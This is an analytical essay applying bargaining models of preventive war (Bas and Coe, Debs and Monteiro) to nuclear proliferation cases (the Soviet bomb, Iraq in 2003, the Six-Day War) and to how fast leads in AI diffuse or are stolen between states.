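The figures below come from solving their equations with the running costs and discount factor, assuming that every balance between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that each side is equally likely to make the offer. If λ is 0.05, so that a balance lasts 20 years on average, the states stay at peace whenever A's chance of winning is between 0.06 and 0.94. If λ is 0.2, the peaceful range is only 0.27 to 0.73, and more than half of all new balances lead to war.

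In this kind of model, a leader worries as much about losing a lead it expects to win back as about losing one for good, unless the period of parity would be too short for the laggard to attack. Suppose the laggard catches up, bringing the leader's chance of winning down to 0.5, but the leader will later pull ahead again. While the two are level, the laggard can secure a total of 4 by fighting, so the leader can't get more than 6 from that point on, the same as if they stayed level forever.

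The prospect of pulling ahead again can even make things worse for the leader, because the laggard now has an advantage to lose. Applied to the laggard instead of the leader, the threshold formula implies that the laggard attacks during parity if its yearly chance of falling behind again is more than one in three. A leader that foresaw this would expect parity to bring it a war worth 4 rather than a peace worth 6, so it would be more willing to attack while still ahead.

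In their abstract, Bas and Coe list a "large, likely, and durable" shift as the kind most likely to cause war. In the recurring version, though, a short-lived advantage leads a state to fight, because the balance is temporary but the winner of a war keeps the stake through every later technology.

### Fast diffusion and small leads

In the threshold formula, the diffusion rate λ and the power shift are separate numbers, so λ can rise while the shift stays at 0.4. For a technology that improves every month, the two are probably linked, because if rivals copy each advance quickly, the leader never gets far ahead and has less to lose.

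For a rough idea of how long leads in AI last, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each day since January, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or six on a stricter test. The true gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. These figures compare published models on benchmarks. They don't measure theft or military strength, and a stolen model would have no lag.

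Nobody knows how much a month's lead in AI adds to a state's chance of winning a war, so the values here are invented for illustration. Bas and Coe make no such calculation. If each month of lead adds 0.02, a four-month lead adds 0.08 and a seven-month lead adds 0.14. Both are less than the 0.2 total cost of war, so the leader would not attack at any diffusion rate.

If each month adds 0.06 to the leader's chance of winning, four months add 0.24 and war becomes possible. Whether the leader attacks depends on its starting chance. If that chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.66, the leader attacks when λ, the probability of diffusion next year, is above 0.56. If it would fall from 0.74 to 0.5, the threshold is 1, so even certain diffusion next year would not make the leader fight. A leader with only a 0.74 chance of winning has more to gain from taking the whole stake in peace while its lead lasts.

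Yearly periods guarantee the leader the whole stake for at least a year, which is too long if a rival can catch up in four months. With monthly periods, the threshold for the fall from 0.74 to 0.5 is about an 8 per cent chance each month that the rival catches up. A rival that needs four months on average has a 25 per cent chance each month, so the leader attacks.

The result for the 0.08 shift depends on who gains from peace after diffusion. If the laggard took all the gains, as in Fearon's game, a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would be enough to cause war at any λ above 0.72 a year.

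If the lead grows with the time it takes to copy the technology, slower diffusion isn't always safer. Suppose a month of lead is worth 0.02, the lead lasts about as long as a rival needs on average to catch up, and the two sides are evenly matched after that. If copying takes less than about a year, the lead is too small to fight for. If it takes more than about 27 years, the loss is too far away to fight over. In between, the leader attacks. Slowing a rival so that it needs two years to catch up instead of four months would therefore give the leader a motive for war it didn't have before.

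A leak can quickly erase a large lead. If each month of lead adds 0.02 to the leader's chance of winning, a 20-month lead gives it the 0.9 chance in the running example. If the laggard can close the gap only by stealing the leader's latest model, and theft would bring it level at once, a theft risk of more than 11 per cent a year is enough to make the leader attack. A leader whose rivals are always four months behind has much less to lose from a single theft.

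## When the rival's progress is hidden: the Soviet bomb and Iraq

A real weapons programme usually gets closer to success as it goes on, and its rivals see only part of the progress. Both facts affect when a leader would attack. They may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had an atomic bomb, but later invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear programme.

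### Why a leader may wait

In one version of Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the diffusion rate λ rises over time until it reaches a ceiling. Proposition 4 shows that if the power shift is larger than the total cost of war, the leader's case for attacking grows stronger each year until λ stops rising. A leader may therefore tolerate a rival's programme for years and then attack it.

With the running numbers, the leader gains 0.2 by putting off war for a year, but if the laggard catches up in that year, the leader loses 2, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore better as long as λ is below about 0.11. This is the threshold from the basic model, but here the leader compares it only with the risk in the coming year, so it will wait this year even if it knows the risk will be far higher in three years.

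The laggard may get the weapon before the leader attacks. Suppose the leader puts the laggard's chance of success at 1 per cent a year from 1946 to 1950, 5 per cent in 1951, 10 per cent in 1952 and 30 per cent a year after that. The leader will wait until 1953 to attack, but there is a 19 per cent chance that the laggard will have the weapon by then. Bas and Coe call such a laggard lucky. They point out that a technology can spread without a war even though the leader was willing to fight, because it missed its chance.

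Secrecy improves the laggard's odds. A leader that could see all of the laggard's progress would attack just before the laggard succeeded, but a leader that sees none of it has to rely on an estimate. Suppose it thinks the laggard is equally likely to succeed in any of the next 20 years. The chance that the laggard succeeds in a given year, if it hasn't already, starts at one in 20 and reaches one in nine only in the twelfth year. With the running numbers, the leader would wait until about then to attack, and the laggard would have a better than even chance of succeeding first.

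The laggard gains little by announcing that its programme is going badly, since it would say the same if the programme were going well. Bas and Coe note that inspections change this. A laggard making slow progress may need to let inspectors confirm that to avoid an attack, while one close to success has a strong incentive to keep them out.

### The end of the American nuclear monopoly

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, President Truman wrote himself a note about stockpiling atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin". According to Bas and Coe, historians have documented that senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the United States had done nothing to stop it.

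Through the middle and late 1940s, American intelligence agencies expected a Soviet test by about 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. Some influential analysts expected it much later. Bas and Coe attribute the mistake to poor information about the Soviet programme, ignorance of how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American one, and a belief among some analysts that the United States had cornered the market in fissile material. In their account, American leaders may have been putting off a war until the Soviet bomb was close.

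Bas and Coe describe the early test as luck, but the errors they list all made the Soviet programme look slower than it was. Their model assumes that both sides know the true value of λ. In 1949, the US estimate of λ was probably too low, and the Soviet Union had reason to suspect this because it knew about its own spies. A leader that underestimates the risk waits for the same reason as one that is unlucky, but it is much more likely to act too late.

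Historians usually explain American restraint by the military risks and obstacles. The United States had sent most of its troops home, and Soviet forces could have retaliated in Europe. It had too few bombs and aircraft to destroy all the Soviet targets, and it knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to strike only that. Others, including George Quester and Scott Silverstone, stress moral objections, arguing that an unprovoked attack likely to kill millions of civilians went against American ideals of the time and that officials didn't think the public would support it.

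In a related explanation from 2015, William Spaniel argued that exhaustion after the Second World War made an American preventive war temporarily implausible, and that Moscow built its bomb, and hurried to do so, because it expected the threat to become credible again.

In reply to the argument that the United States was too weak militarily to attack the Soviet Union, Bas and Coe say that it chose to be weak. After the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War, it greatly strengthened its forces in about two years, and it could have done the same between 1946 and 1948. They think it saw no need to because it expected to have several more years before the Soviets had a bomb.

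Bas and Coe admit that they can't tell from their model whether high costs were enough to prevent a war or whether the low estimate was also necessary. The historian Michael Gordin, whom they cite, considers lack of preparation the most important factor, though he also thinks the long estimate discouraged a strike. Bas and Coe cite no American plan to wait and then attack when the Soviet bomb was near. Without such a plan, the record supports only the weaker claim that officials felt no urgency.

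### Time to prepare

If an attack takes four periods to prepare and λ is constant, the chance that the window is still open when the leader is ready is (1 − λ)⁴. The table below gives this chance and the value of preparing, in years of the whole stake. The value of preparing is war's advantage over the best peace, multiplied by this chance and discounted for the four-period delay. The calculation assumes that the leader holds the whole stake while it prepares.

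| Diffusion rate λ | Chance that the window is still open | Value of preparing to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | none, because peace is better |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

When an attack takes time to prepare, faster diffusion strengthens the leader's motive only until λ reaches about 0.23. Beyond that, the motive weakens because the laggard will probably catch up before the attack is ready. At any constant diffusion rate, preparing is worth at most about 0.16 of one year's stake, so a leader would not begin if it cost more than that.

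The window is more likely to stay open if preparations are shorter. Over two periods, matching the two-year American build-up, the chances that it stays open are 0.90, 0.64 and 0.25. But a leader that needs two years to prepare has to start two years before it wants to attack. In the example with the rising risk, it would have to begin in 1951, when the risk for the coming year was still only 5 per cent.

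If a rival in AI catches up in four months on average, a leader that also needs four months to prepare an attack would be ready in time about one time in three. The leader would have a better chance if its forces were already in place or if a quicker, more limited attack would be enough.

### When the laggard chooses whether to arm

Bas and Coe's 2012 model takes the laggard's programme as given. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state decides to make. If the leader can see the decision, the threat of preventive war deters the laggard from arming, and there is peace. If the leader can't see it, the laggard may try to present the new weapon as a fait accompli, and the leader may strike without conclusive evidence that the laggard is arming.

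Their basic game has two periods. In the first, the laggard decides whether to arm, which costs it k and shifts the balance of power in the second period. If it arms, the leader detects this with probability s. There are no false alarms, so a signal is proof. The leader then either attacks, which stops the programme, or makes an offer. In the running example, the power shift is 0.4, worth 0.36 today because it comes a period later, and war costs the two sides 0.2 between them. War is possible if two conditions hold:

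- Preventing the shift is worth a war. The discounted shift must be larger than the total cost of war, and here 0.36 is larger than 0.2.
- Arming in secret is worth the risk. The discounted shift, multiplied by the chance 1 − s that the leader misses it, must be larger than k.

If arming costs 0.1, the second condition holds whenever s is below about 0.72. Above that level, arming isn't worthwhile because the laggard is too likely to be caught, so it doesn't arm and the leader doesn't attack.

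Below that level, neither side can settle on one course of action. If the laggard always armed, the leader would always attack, and arming would be pointless. If the laggard never armed, the leader would never attack without evidence, and the laggard could safely arm. In the equilibrium both therefore act partly at random. The laggard arms with probability

q = 1 / [s + (1 − s) × 0.36/0.2],

and a leader that has seen no evidence keeps the peace with probability

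r = 0.1 / [(1 − s) × 0.36].

If it sees evidence, it always attacks. Chance here stands for what the other side cannot predict, so a leader doesn't need to decide at random.

| Chance of detection s | Laggard arms | War | Share of wars against a laggard that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 72% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 64% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 60% | 2% |
| 0.75 | never | never | none |

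Debs and Monteiro prove that the pattern in the last two columns is general. Better detection makes war less likely and reduces the share of wars in which the leader mistakenly attacks a laggard that wasn't arming. With these numbers, the chance of war falls only from 72 to 60 per cent as detection rises from zero to 70 per cent, then drops straight to zero just above 72 per cent detection.

In the same range, the laggard arms more often as detection improves. The leader relies more on its intelligence and attacks less often when it detects no arming, so arming becomes safer for a laggard that goes undetected.

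After seeing no evidence, the leader attacks only if it puts the chance that the laggard is arming at 56 per cent (0.2/0.36) or more. If war cost each side 0.02 instead of 0.1, that threshold would fall to 11 per cent. A leader that expected an easy victory could therefore rationally attack a rival that was probably not arming.

Debs and Monteiro also study a version of the model that repeats without end, in which a preventive war stops the laggard from arming for a set number of periods. The laggard is much harder to deter in this version because it pays for the weapon once but benefits from it forever. With the numbers from the running example and the same cost of arming, the leader has to detect at least 97 per cent of the laggard's attempts to arm in order to deter it.

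Concessions can help by giving the laggard something to lose. If a war would keep the laggard down permanently, a deal can work when the chance of detection is above about 92 per cent. If the war would do so for only three years, a chance of 83 per cent is enough. A more effective war makes a deal harder, because the leader would rather fight than keep making concessions. Debs and Monteiro show that a deal can remain impossible even when both states are very patient.

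### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq as their main case. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) presents their theory as a new explanation of the war. The United States attacked a much weaker state without conclusive evidence that it was building nuclear weapons, and found no active programme after the invasion. Their model can produce this outcome even when the leader judges the odds correctly and is honest about its reasons.

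The political scientist David Lake, whose own article on the war they criticise, replied on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that their article was an important addition to bargaining theory. In his view, its main innovation is the lag between an investment and the change in military power, which gives the United States a window to attack. He also points to a cheap and effective war and to uncertainty about the programme.

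The model fits the outcome in Iraq better than it fits the evidence that came before the war. It allows no false alarms, so every mistaken war in it begins when the leader has seen no sign of the rival's progress. In 2002 and 2003, American officials publicly presented evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out to be wrong. A war that starts from false evidence is a different kind of mistake, and a government could make it less likely by checking its evidence better.

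Iraq's handling of inspections is also hard to fit into this account. By Bas and Coe's reasoning, a state with little to hide should have let inspectors confirm that, yet Iraq stopped cooperating with United Nations inspectors in 1998 and readmitted them only in late 2002. One possible reason is that a weak state may fear its other enemies will learn what inspectors find.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that the same war happened because arming against Iraq year after year had made peace more costly than war. This resembles Powell's argument about the cost of deterrence and doesn't depend on uncertainty about an Iraqi programme. Coe's explanation and the one based on uncertainty could both be partly right, but if the cost of containment was decisive, better intelligence about Iraq's weapons would not have prevented the war.

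### Watching a programme advance

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the laggard arms in one step. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a programme that progresses over time, and the leader sometimes learns how far it has got. Coe's dissertation contains an early version of the model, written with Bas. In that version, the laggard has to complete two stages, such as making enough fissile material and then building a usable bomb. Each period it has a fixed chance of finishing its current stage, and it may finish both in one period. The leader sometimes learns which stage the laggard has reached, and always learns at once if the laggard gets the weapon.

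If there is no agreement against arming, the laggard always tries to build a weapon, because the model treats a programme as free and a weapon brings better terms. If the leader knows that the laggard is in the second stage, it faces the same decision as in the 2012 model. With the running example's numbers, it attacks if the laggard's yearly chance of success is above 0.11. A leader that would not attack a laggard it knows to be in the second stage never attacks.

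A leader that would attack at the second stage tolerates the programme until it learns that the laggard has reached that stage or goes too long without news. Suppose the laggard has a 30 per cent chance each year of finishing the first stage and a 20 per cent chance of finishing the second. A leader that last knew the laggard to be in the first stage should put the chance that it has moved on at 26 per cent after one year without news, 42 per cent after two and 70 per cent after five. The silence is ambiguous, because a laggard that had reached the second stage might have built the bomb by now, and the leader would have heard. If the first stage is at least as easy as the second, the leader eventually becomes almost certain that the laggard has reached the second, but if the second is easier, some doubt always remains.

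Coe's draft describes several possible outcomes. The laggard may get the weapon before the leader is worried, as the Soviet Union did. The leader may learn that the programme has advanced and strike, as Israel did against reactors in Iraq and Syria. Or tension may build, ease when new information shows that the programme is still at an early stage, and then build again. Coe compares this last pattern to the crises over Iraq in the 1990s, which eased when inspectors reported that its programmes were rudimentary.

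Wars in this model can also be mistaken, but the laggard really is trying to get the weapon, and the leader is wrong only about how close it is. Iraq in 2003 had no active nuclear programme, so it fits Debs and Monteiro's kind of mistake better.

The table below comes from solving the draft's equations with the running numbers and the same chances of finishing each stage. In this case the laggard accepts a share of zero while its programme continues, because it would also get nothing from a war.

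| Yearly chance that the leader learns the stage | Years without news before it attacks | Laggard gets the weapon | Share of wars that come too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 16% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 27% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 27% | 12% |

A war is "too early" if the laggard was still in the first stage. Better intelligence sharply reduces the number of these wars, but it also makes the laggard more likely to get the weapon, because a leader that expects news soon is willing to wait for it. Coe found the same in simulations across many parameter values. Small improvements to poor intelligence can make the spread of weapons more likely, while good intelligence generally makes it less likely.

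Slowing the laggard can also backfire. If sabotage halved the chance of finishing the second stage to 10 per cent, below the threshold of 0.11, the leader would never attack and the laggard would be certain to get the weapon, after a little over 12 years on average. Bas and Coe warn in the 2016 article that policies meant to delay nuclear programmes or monitor them better may encourage the spread of weapons. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that they extend the warning to missile defence and recommend judging each policy by its effect on each state that might seek the weapon.

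The draft also covers agreements not to arm. The laggard will comply only if a deal gives it more than it would get without one, and the leader will agree only if it loses nothing. Both conditions can be met only if there would otherwise be a risk of war, because war is the only thing in the model that destroys value. If the leader would never fight, no deal is possible. A laggard may even start a programme mainly to get a better deal once it has made some progress.

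Bas and Coe concluded in 2016 that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of it explain the character and outcome of most historical encounters between a state seeking nuclear weapons and a possible attacker. They present this as contrary to earlier studies. The cases in Coe's draft are weaker evidence because he writes that he builds his models to explain particular cases. The Israeli strikes also differ from wars in the model, because they destroyed reactors but did not settle a whole dispute.

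### Why better detection has opposite effects

In Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection prevents wars. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, it helps the leader and harms the laggard, because the leader can wait to attack until the laggard is about to succeed. The results differ because Debs and Monteiro's laggard can decide not to arm, so a good chance of being caught can deter it. Bas and Coe's laggard always tries to arm, so detection can change only the timing of the leader's attack.

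The 2016 model is in between. The laggard chooses whether to invest, but without an agreement the leader reacts only to progress, not to the investment itself. Intelligence about whether a programme exists therefore matters mainly for enforcing a deal, while intelligence about how far it has advanced affects when the leader would attack.

Deterrence also requires better detection when arming costs less. In the two-period example, the leader can deter a laggard by detecting 72 per cent of attempts if the weapon costs 0.1, but must detect 97 per cent if it costs 0.01. As the cost approaches zero, deterrence requires almost perfect detection. Coe's draft treats the direct cost of a nuclear programme as negligible, which is plausible for a rich state that badly wants a bomb but less so for a poor one.

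Better detection is therefore most likely to prevent war when the laggard's programme is expensive and easy to give up. If the laggard is determined and the programme is cheap, better detection mostly helps the leader time an attack. The leader can influence which situation it faces, for example by offering terms that make stopping worthwhile for the laggard.

### Stolen model weights

A rival that trains its own advanced AI model needs large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. The leader can look for these, much as it would look for a reactor, and roughly estimate the rival's progress. This resembles the 2016 model. Stealing the weights of a finished model is different, because the thief leaves the original in place and the leader may not know that a copy exists.

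Stealing a model's weights resembles the Soviet case in one respect, since spies helped the Soviet Union catch up before the United States expected it. But the Soviet Union still had to produce fissile material and test a bomb, and the United States detected the test within weeks. A state with stolen weights has nothing comparable to test, and it can run the model in private. As in Iraq, the leader doesn't know whether its rival has anything at all. Theft may also be cheap compared with training a model, and the chance of detecting it may be low. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a leader may attack on suspicion alone under those conditions.

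In their model, however, the leader can still act before the balance of power shifts, and in Bas and Coe's models it learns at once when the laggard succeeds. Both assumptions may fail when weights are stolen. Suppose again that the laggard can catch up only by theft and then draws level at once, but that the leader can't detect the theft. If λ is 0.2, attacking a laggard without a copy is worth 0.57 more to the leader than peace. Attacking one that already has a copy is worth at least 2 less than peace, because the leader would be fighting an equal. The leader should therefore attack only if it thinks the chance that the theft has already happened is below about 22 per cent.

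At that diffusion rate, the chance is 20 per cent after one year and 36 per cent after two. A leader that needed two years to prepare an attack would no longer have a reason to attack. In the 2016 model, a long silence makes the leader more willing to attack because the rival is probably close to the weapon, but when theft is undetectable, a long silence can make the leader less willing because the rival may already have it.

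A secret copy of the leader's AI gives the laggard no bargaining power until the leader believes it exists, and a laggard without a copy could also claim to have one. A laggard with a copy could prove it by showing what the model can do, but if the copy hasn't yet added much to its military strength, this could provoke the attack it wants to avoid.

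## The laggard's motive before the leader has the technology

A laggard may attack before the leader has the technology, because once the leader succeeds, the laggard's chance of winning a war will drop, from 0.5 to 0.1 in the running example.

In the first stage of Bas and Coe's game, neither state has the technology. In each period the leader, A, gets it with probability λA and the laggard, B, with probability λB. If only A gets it, the game moves to A's monopoly, in which B catches up with probability λ per period, as before.

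### The expected shift and the surplus

Two quantities decide whether B attacks in the first stage. One is the expected shift, Δp, which is the average change in A's chance of winning over the next period:

Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p10 − p00) + (1 − λA)λB(p01 − p00) + λAλB(p11 − p00).

Here p01 is A's chance of winning when only B has the technology. The three terms cover success by A alone, by B alone and by both at once. If Δp is positive, A's chance of winning is expected to rise. If A has a 25 per cent chance of success next year and B has none, Δp is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

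The other quantity, B's surplus SB, is how much more B expects to get from the later stages than it could get by fighting in them. A later stage that ends in war adds nothing to the surplus. A peaceful one can add up to (cA + cB)/(1 − δ), the whole saving from avoiding war, which is 2 with the running numbers.

Bas and Coe print their Proposition 5 for the case in which A expects to lose from the change. With the labels switched, it says that war happens if and only if

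1 − p00 − cB + [δ/(1 − δ)]Δp > 1 + δSB.

The left side is B's yearly payoff from fighting now plus the value of avoiding the fall in power. The right side is the most that peace can give B. A can offer B the whole stake until somebody gets the technology, and B can then hope for the later surplus.

A higher risk of war later therefore makes B more willing to fight now, because it shrinks SB. Levy and other scholars had long argued that fear of a future war can motivate a preventive one. Earlier bargaining models could not represent this, because every shift in them favours the same state, which has no reason to start a war. In Bas and Coe's model, shifts can favour either state.

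An evenly matched race is peaceful at this stage, even if the winner will attack. If both states are equally likely to succeed, and success would help each by the same amount, Δp is zero and neither gains by fighting early. Bas and Coe give such a case with nearly the same numbers as the running example.

In another of their cases, war happens only before the technology arrives. One state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war. Each year it has a 1 per cent chance of getting the technology, while its rival has a 25 per cent chance. If the rival succeeded, the first state's chance of winning would fall to 0.1, so the first state attacks at once. If it had waited and the rival had succeeded, there would have been peace, because the rival would have had only a 5 per cent yearly risk of losing its lead, too low to be worth a war.

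The laggard's own prospects matter as much as the leader's. If success would help B as much as it would help A, Δp in the running example is 0.4 × (λA − λB). With fast copying after either side's success, a laggard with no chance of developing the technology first attacks if the leader's yearly chance is above 17 per cent. If the laggard has a 10 per cent yearly chance, it attacks only if the leader's is above 28 per cent. This fits Bas and Coe's advice that when two rivals each have a patron arming them, the patrons should closely match changes in supplies to limit shocks to the balance of power.

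### The Six-Day War

Bas and Coe illustrate the first stage with the war of 5–10 June 1967, in which Israel defeated Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear weapons programmes, but Israel's, centred on the reactor at Dimona, was far closer to a bomb. Both states had seen what nuclear weapons did for other countries. The expected shift in power strongly favoured Israel, so under Proposition 5 Egypt had a substantial incentive to attack. In this reading, Israel thought Egyptian troop movements into the Sinai were the prelude to such an attack, so it struck Egypt's air force first.

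The proposition predicts an attack by the laggard, but Israel, the leader, started this war. Egypt's preventive motive can explain the war only if Israel struck because it feared that motive, which would make the Israeli strike pre-emptive. Israel could have had that fear even if Egypt had no such motive, and the evidence for the fear is much better than the evidence for the motive.

Avner Cohen's *Crossing the Threshold* (2007) uses Israeli sources to document the fear of an Egyptian attack on the Dimona reactor. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, worried in 1965 that the world would side with Egypt if it bombed Dimona. Senior intelligence officers did not take Egyptian threats of preventive war very seriously, but they thought a raid on Dimona alone was realistic. At first the fear made Israel more cautious. In late 1966 Rabin cited the reactor's vulnerability as a reason to limit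 military action against Syria.

The fear grew in May 1967, when Egyptian aircraft flew over Dimona on the 17th and 26th and Israeli fighters failed to stop them, according to the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War*. After the second flight, Rabin told the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, about an intercepted message that suggested coordination between Egyptian fighters and bombers. War on the Rocks reports that General Ezer Weizman argued that Israel had to strike first to save the reactor.

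Evidence from the Egyptian side points the other way. *Missing the mark* (Elbahtimy, 2018), which draws mainly on Arabic-language sources, finds that Dimona played only a marginal part in Egypt's path to war. Egyptian planners studied an attack on the reactor but never carried it out, and in Elbahtimy's account Egypt slid into the war by miscalculation. *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls the contrast between Egyptian and Israeli perceptions "profound".

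Egypt seems to have come close to attacking. The Wilson Center's essay describes an air strike planned for the morning of 27 May, which President Nasser cancelled after American and Soviet warnings. The targets included Israeli air bases and probably Dimona. The essay leaves open whether the reactor was a high priority for Egypt or mostly an Israeli obsession, since Egyptian military and political records remain closed. Most historians explain the crisis without the nuclear programme, citing false Soviet reports that Israel was about to attack Syria and Nasser's decisions to mass troops, remove the United Nations force and close the Strait of Tiran.

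Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez give the nuclear motive the most weight. In an essay excerpted by History News Network, they write that fear of an Israeli bomb was a central motive for the Soviet Union and Egypt to provoke the 1967 crisis deliberately. Daigle (2009), reviewing their book *Foxbats over Dimona*, finds the evidence too circumstantial, but notes that a Russian air force spokesman later confirmed their claim that Soviet pilots had flown over Dimona. Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, uses Egyptian minutes of talks in Moscow in late May, in which the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tells the Egyptians that what they have achieved is enough.

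Bas and Coe acknowledge the controversy and say they want only to explore the logic of one view. Their case also does not fit well with a stage where neither side has the technology because, according to Cohen, Israeli teams assembled improvised but working nuclear devices during the crisis, before the fighting began. He thinks Eshkol had not yet decided to go that far and that, without the war, Israel might have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. λA is fixed in the model, but here the fear of an attack seems to have sped up the programme that Egypt would have wanted to stop.

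### What faster copying does to the laggard

In Bas and Coe's game, faster copying shortens the laggard's period of weakness but doesn't help the laggard, and beyond a certain rate it makes the laggard worse off.

Take the simplest case, λB = 0, in which the laggard can get the technology only by copying it. Before A succeeds, A is willing to concede the whole stake to avoid a war, so B may enter A's monopoly holding everything. A can then demand the 8 that it could get by fighting, so B keeps 2 of the stake's total value of 10. In general, B's payoff from a peaceful monopoly is

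(1 − p10 + cA)/(1 − δ).

The diffusion rate λ does not appear in this formula. If B will catch up sooner, A expects to lose its advantage sooner and demands a larger share in the meantime. The increase in A's share exactly cancels what B gains by catching up earlier.

| Yearly chance that the laggard catches up (λ) | Leader's share until then | Laggard's share until then | Laggard's total payoff |
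|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.2 | war | war | 0 |

At λ = 0.11, the leader's threshold for attacking, A would need the whole stake to refrain from attacking. Above that threshold, B cannot offer enough, so A attacks and B's total falls from 2 to 0.

Bas and Coe don't work out what this does to B's decision in the first stage, but it follows from Proposition 5. With the running numbers, Δp is 0.4 × λA. B's expected surplus is 2 × λA if the monopoly will be peaceful and zero if it will end in war. So B attacks in the first stage under these conditions:

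- if λ is below 0.11: 0.4 + 3.6λA > 1 + 1.8λA, which means λA > 1/3
- if λ is above 0.11: 0.4 + 3.6λA > 1, which means λA > 1/6

Adding up the payoffs directly gives the same answer. With λA = 1/3, B gets the whole stake until A succeeds and a total of 2 from then on, so waiting is worth (1 + 0.6)/0.4 = 4 today. With λA = 1/6, B gets the whole stake until A succeeds and nothing afterward, so waiting is worth 1/0.25 = 4. Fighting at once is also worth 4, so B is indifferent in both cases.

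Fast copying therefore halves the threshold. Suppose the laggard thinks the leader will need four years on average to get the technology, which is a 25 per cent chance each year. The laggard then attacks if it expects to copy the technology quickly, but not if it expects to copy it slowly. It would be better off if it could promise to copy slowly, but it cannot credibly commit to that. A leader that protects its secrets well enough to push λ below 0.11 would also make the laggard less likely to attack before the leader has the technology.

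The exact cancelling depends on who keeps the savings from peace. If A could always demand the most that B would accept, B would get nothing until it caught up and 0.4 a year after that. B's total would be zero if it never caught up, rise with λ to 2 at λ = 0.11, and drop back to zero once A preferred war. B would attack only if the leader's chance of success exceeded a threshold, which would rise from 1/6 to 1/3 over the same range and then fall back to 1/6. Some diffusion would therefore make the laggard less inclined to attack, but diffusion fast enough to make the leader attack would remove that effect.

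### If the leader would not fight for its lead

The result reverses if the laggard is sure that the leader won't start a war to protect its monopoly, because the leader then has no threat to back a demand for concessions in advance. Suppose each state's share instead follows the balance of power, so B gets 0.1 a year during A's monopoly and 0.5 a year once it catches up.

If A is about to get the technology, B compares fighting now, worth 0.4 a year, with waiting through the monopoly. In steady yearly payoffs, waiting is worth

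[0.1(1 − δ) + 0.5δλ] / [1 − δ(1 − λ)].

This comes to 0.22 at λ = 0.05 and 0.43 at λ = 0.5, so the laggard fights at the slower copying rate and waits at the faster one. Fighting and waiting are equally good at λ = 1/3, which corresponds to an average wait of three years.

This peace is not an outcome of Bas and Coe's game. At λ = 0.5, peace gives A only 0.57 a year, while war would give it 0.8, so something outside the model has to keep A from attacking. It might be moral objections, like those some historians see behind American restraint in the 1940s, or a lack of forces ready to attack.

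The table shows, for both versions, how high A's yearly chance of success must be for B to attack. In the right-hand column, shares follow power at every stage, so B gets half the stake until A succeeds.

| Yearly chance that the laggard catches up (λ) | Leader would fight and can demand payment in advance | Leader would not fight, and shares follow power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 10% |
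| 0.2 | 17% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 17% | never attacks |

The first two rows may look odd because the laggard is more warlike when the leader is less so. In the right-hand column, the leader also never offers more than an even split before it has the technology, and a laggard that copies slowly needs much more than that to make up for a long period of weakness.

The results differ depending on whether the leader, once ahead, could credibly threaten war to extract concessions that compensate for its later loss. The American nuclear monopoly is only a partial guide to whether it could. Bas and Coe think the pattern of concessions in those years is consistent with their model, because the Soviet Union avoided provoking the United States until it had its own bomb and then became bolder. But during the monopoly the Soviet Union was also consolidating its control of eastern Europe while the United States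 was bringing its troops home. A leader extracting concessions in advance should have obtained more than caution, so the case looks closer to the version in which the leader would not fight.

To choose waiting over war, the laggard also has to be very sure of the leader's restraint. If A is about to succeed and λ is 0.5, waiting is only slightly better for B than war. Even a 7 per cent chance that A would attack at the start of its monopoly makes fighting first the better choice for B. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies the related fear that a state with decisive AI would use it to override its rival's sovereignty.

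A competitor can copy AI quickly without stealing the weights. *Against racing to AGI* mentions accusations that a competitor distilled models through ordinary paid access, training its own system on their answers. Copying may also happen gradually. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the follower's capability gap each month. If the chance of winning a war moves in proportion to that gap, and half the gap closes each year, waiting is again worth 0.43 to the laggard, because the average share in each year is the same as with a 50 per cent yearly chance of catching up all at once.

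That equivalence holds only if the leader stops advancing. If the leader keeps advancing, the laggard may never catch up by copying, though faster copying leaves it less far behind. Suppose, as before, that each month of lead adds 0.02 to the leader's chance of winning. If shares follow power, a laggard that will always be four months behind can expect 0.42 a year, more than the 0.4 it would get by fighting while the two are level. A laggard that will always be ten months behind can expect only 0.3, so it would do better to fight.

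### A technology nobody has seen in use

Proposition 5 assumes that both states know what the technology will do. Bas and Coe think this is reasonable when other countries already have it, as with nuclear weapons in 1967. They expect war at this stage to be rare when nobody has the technology yet. Most new technologies change the balance of power only a little, so a state that knows nothing about the next one should expect a small shift.

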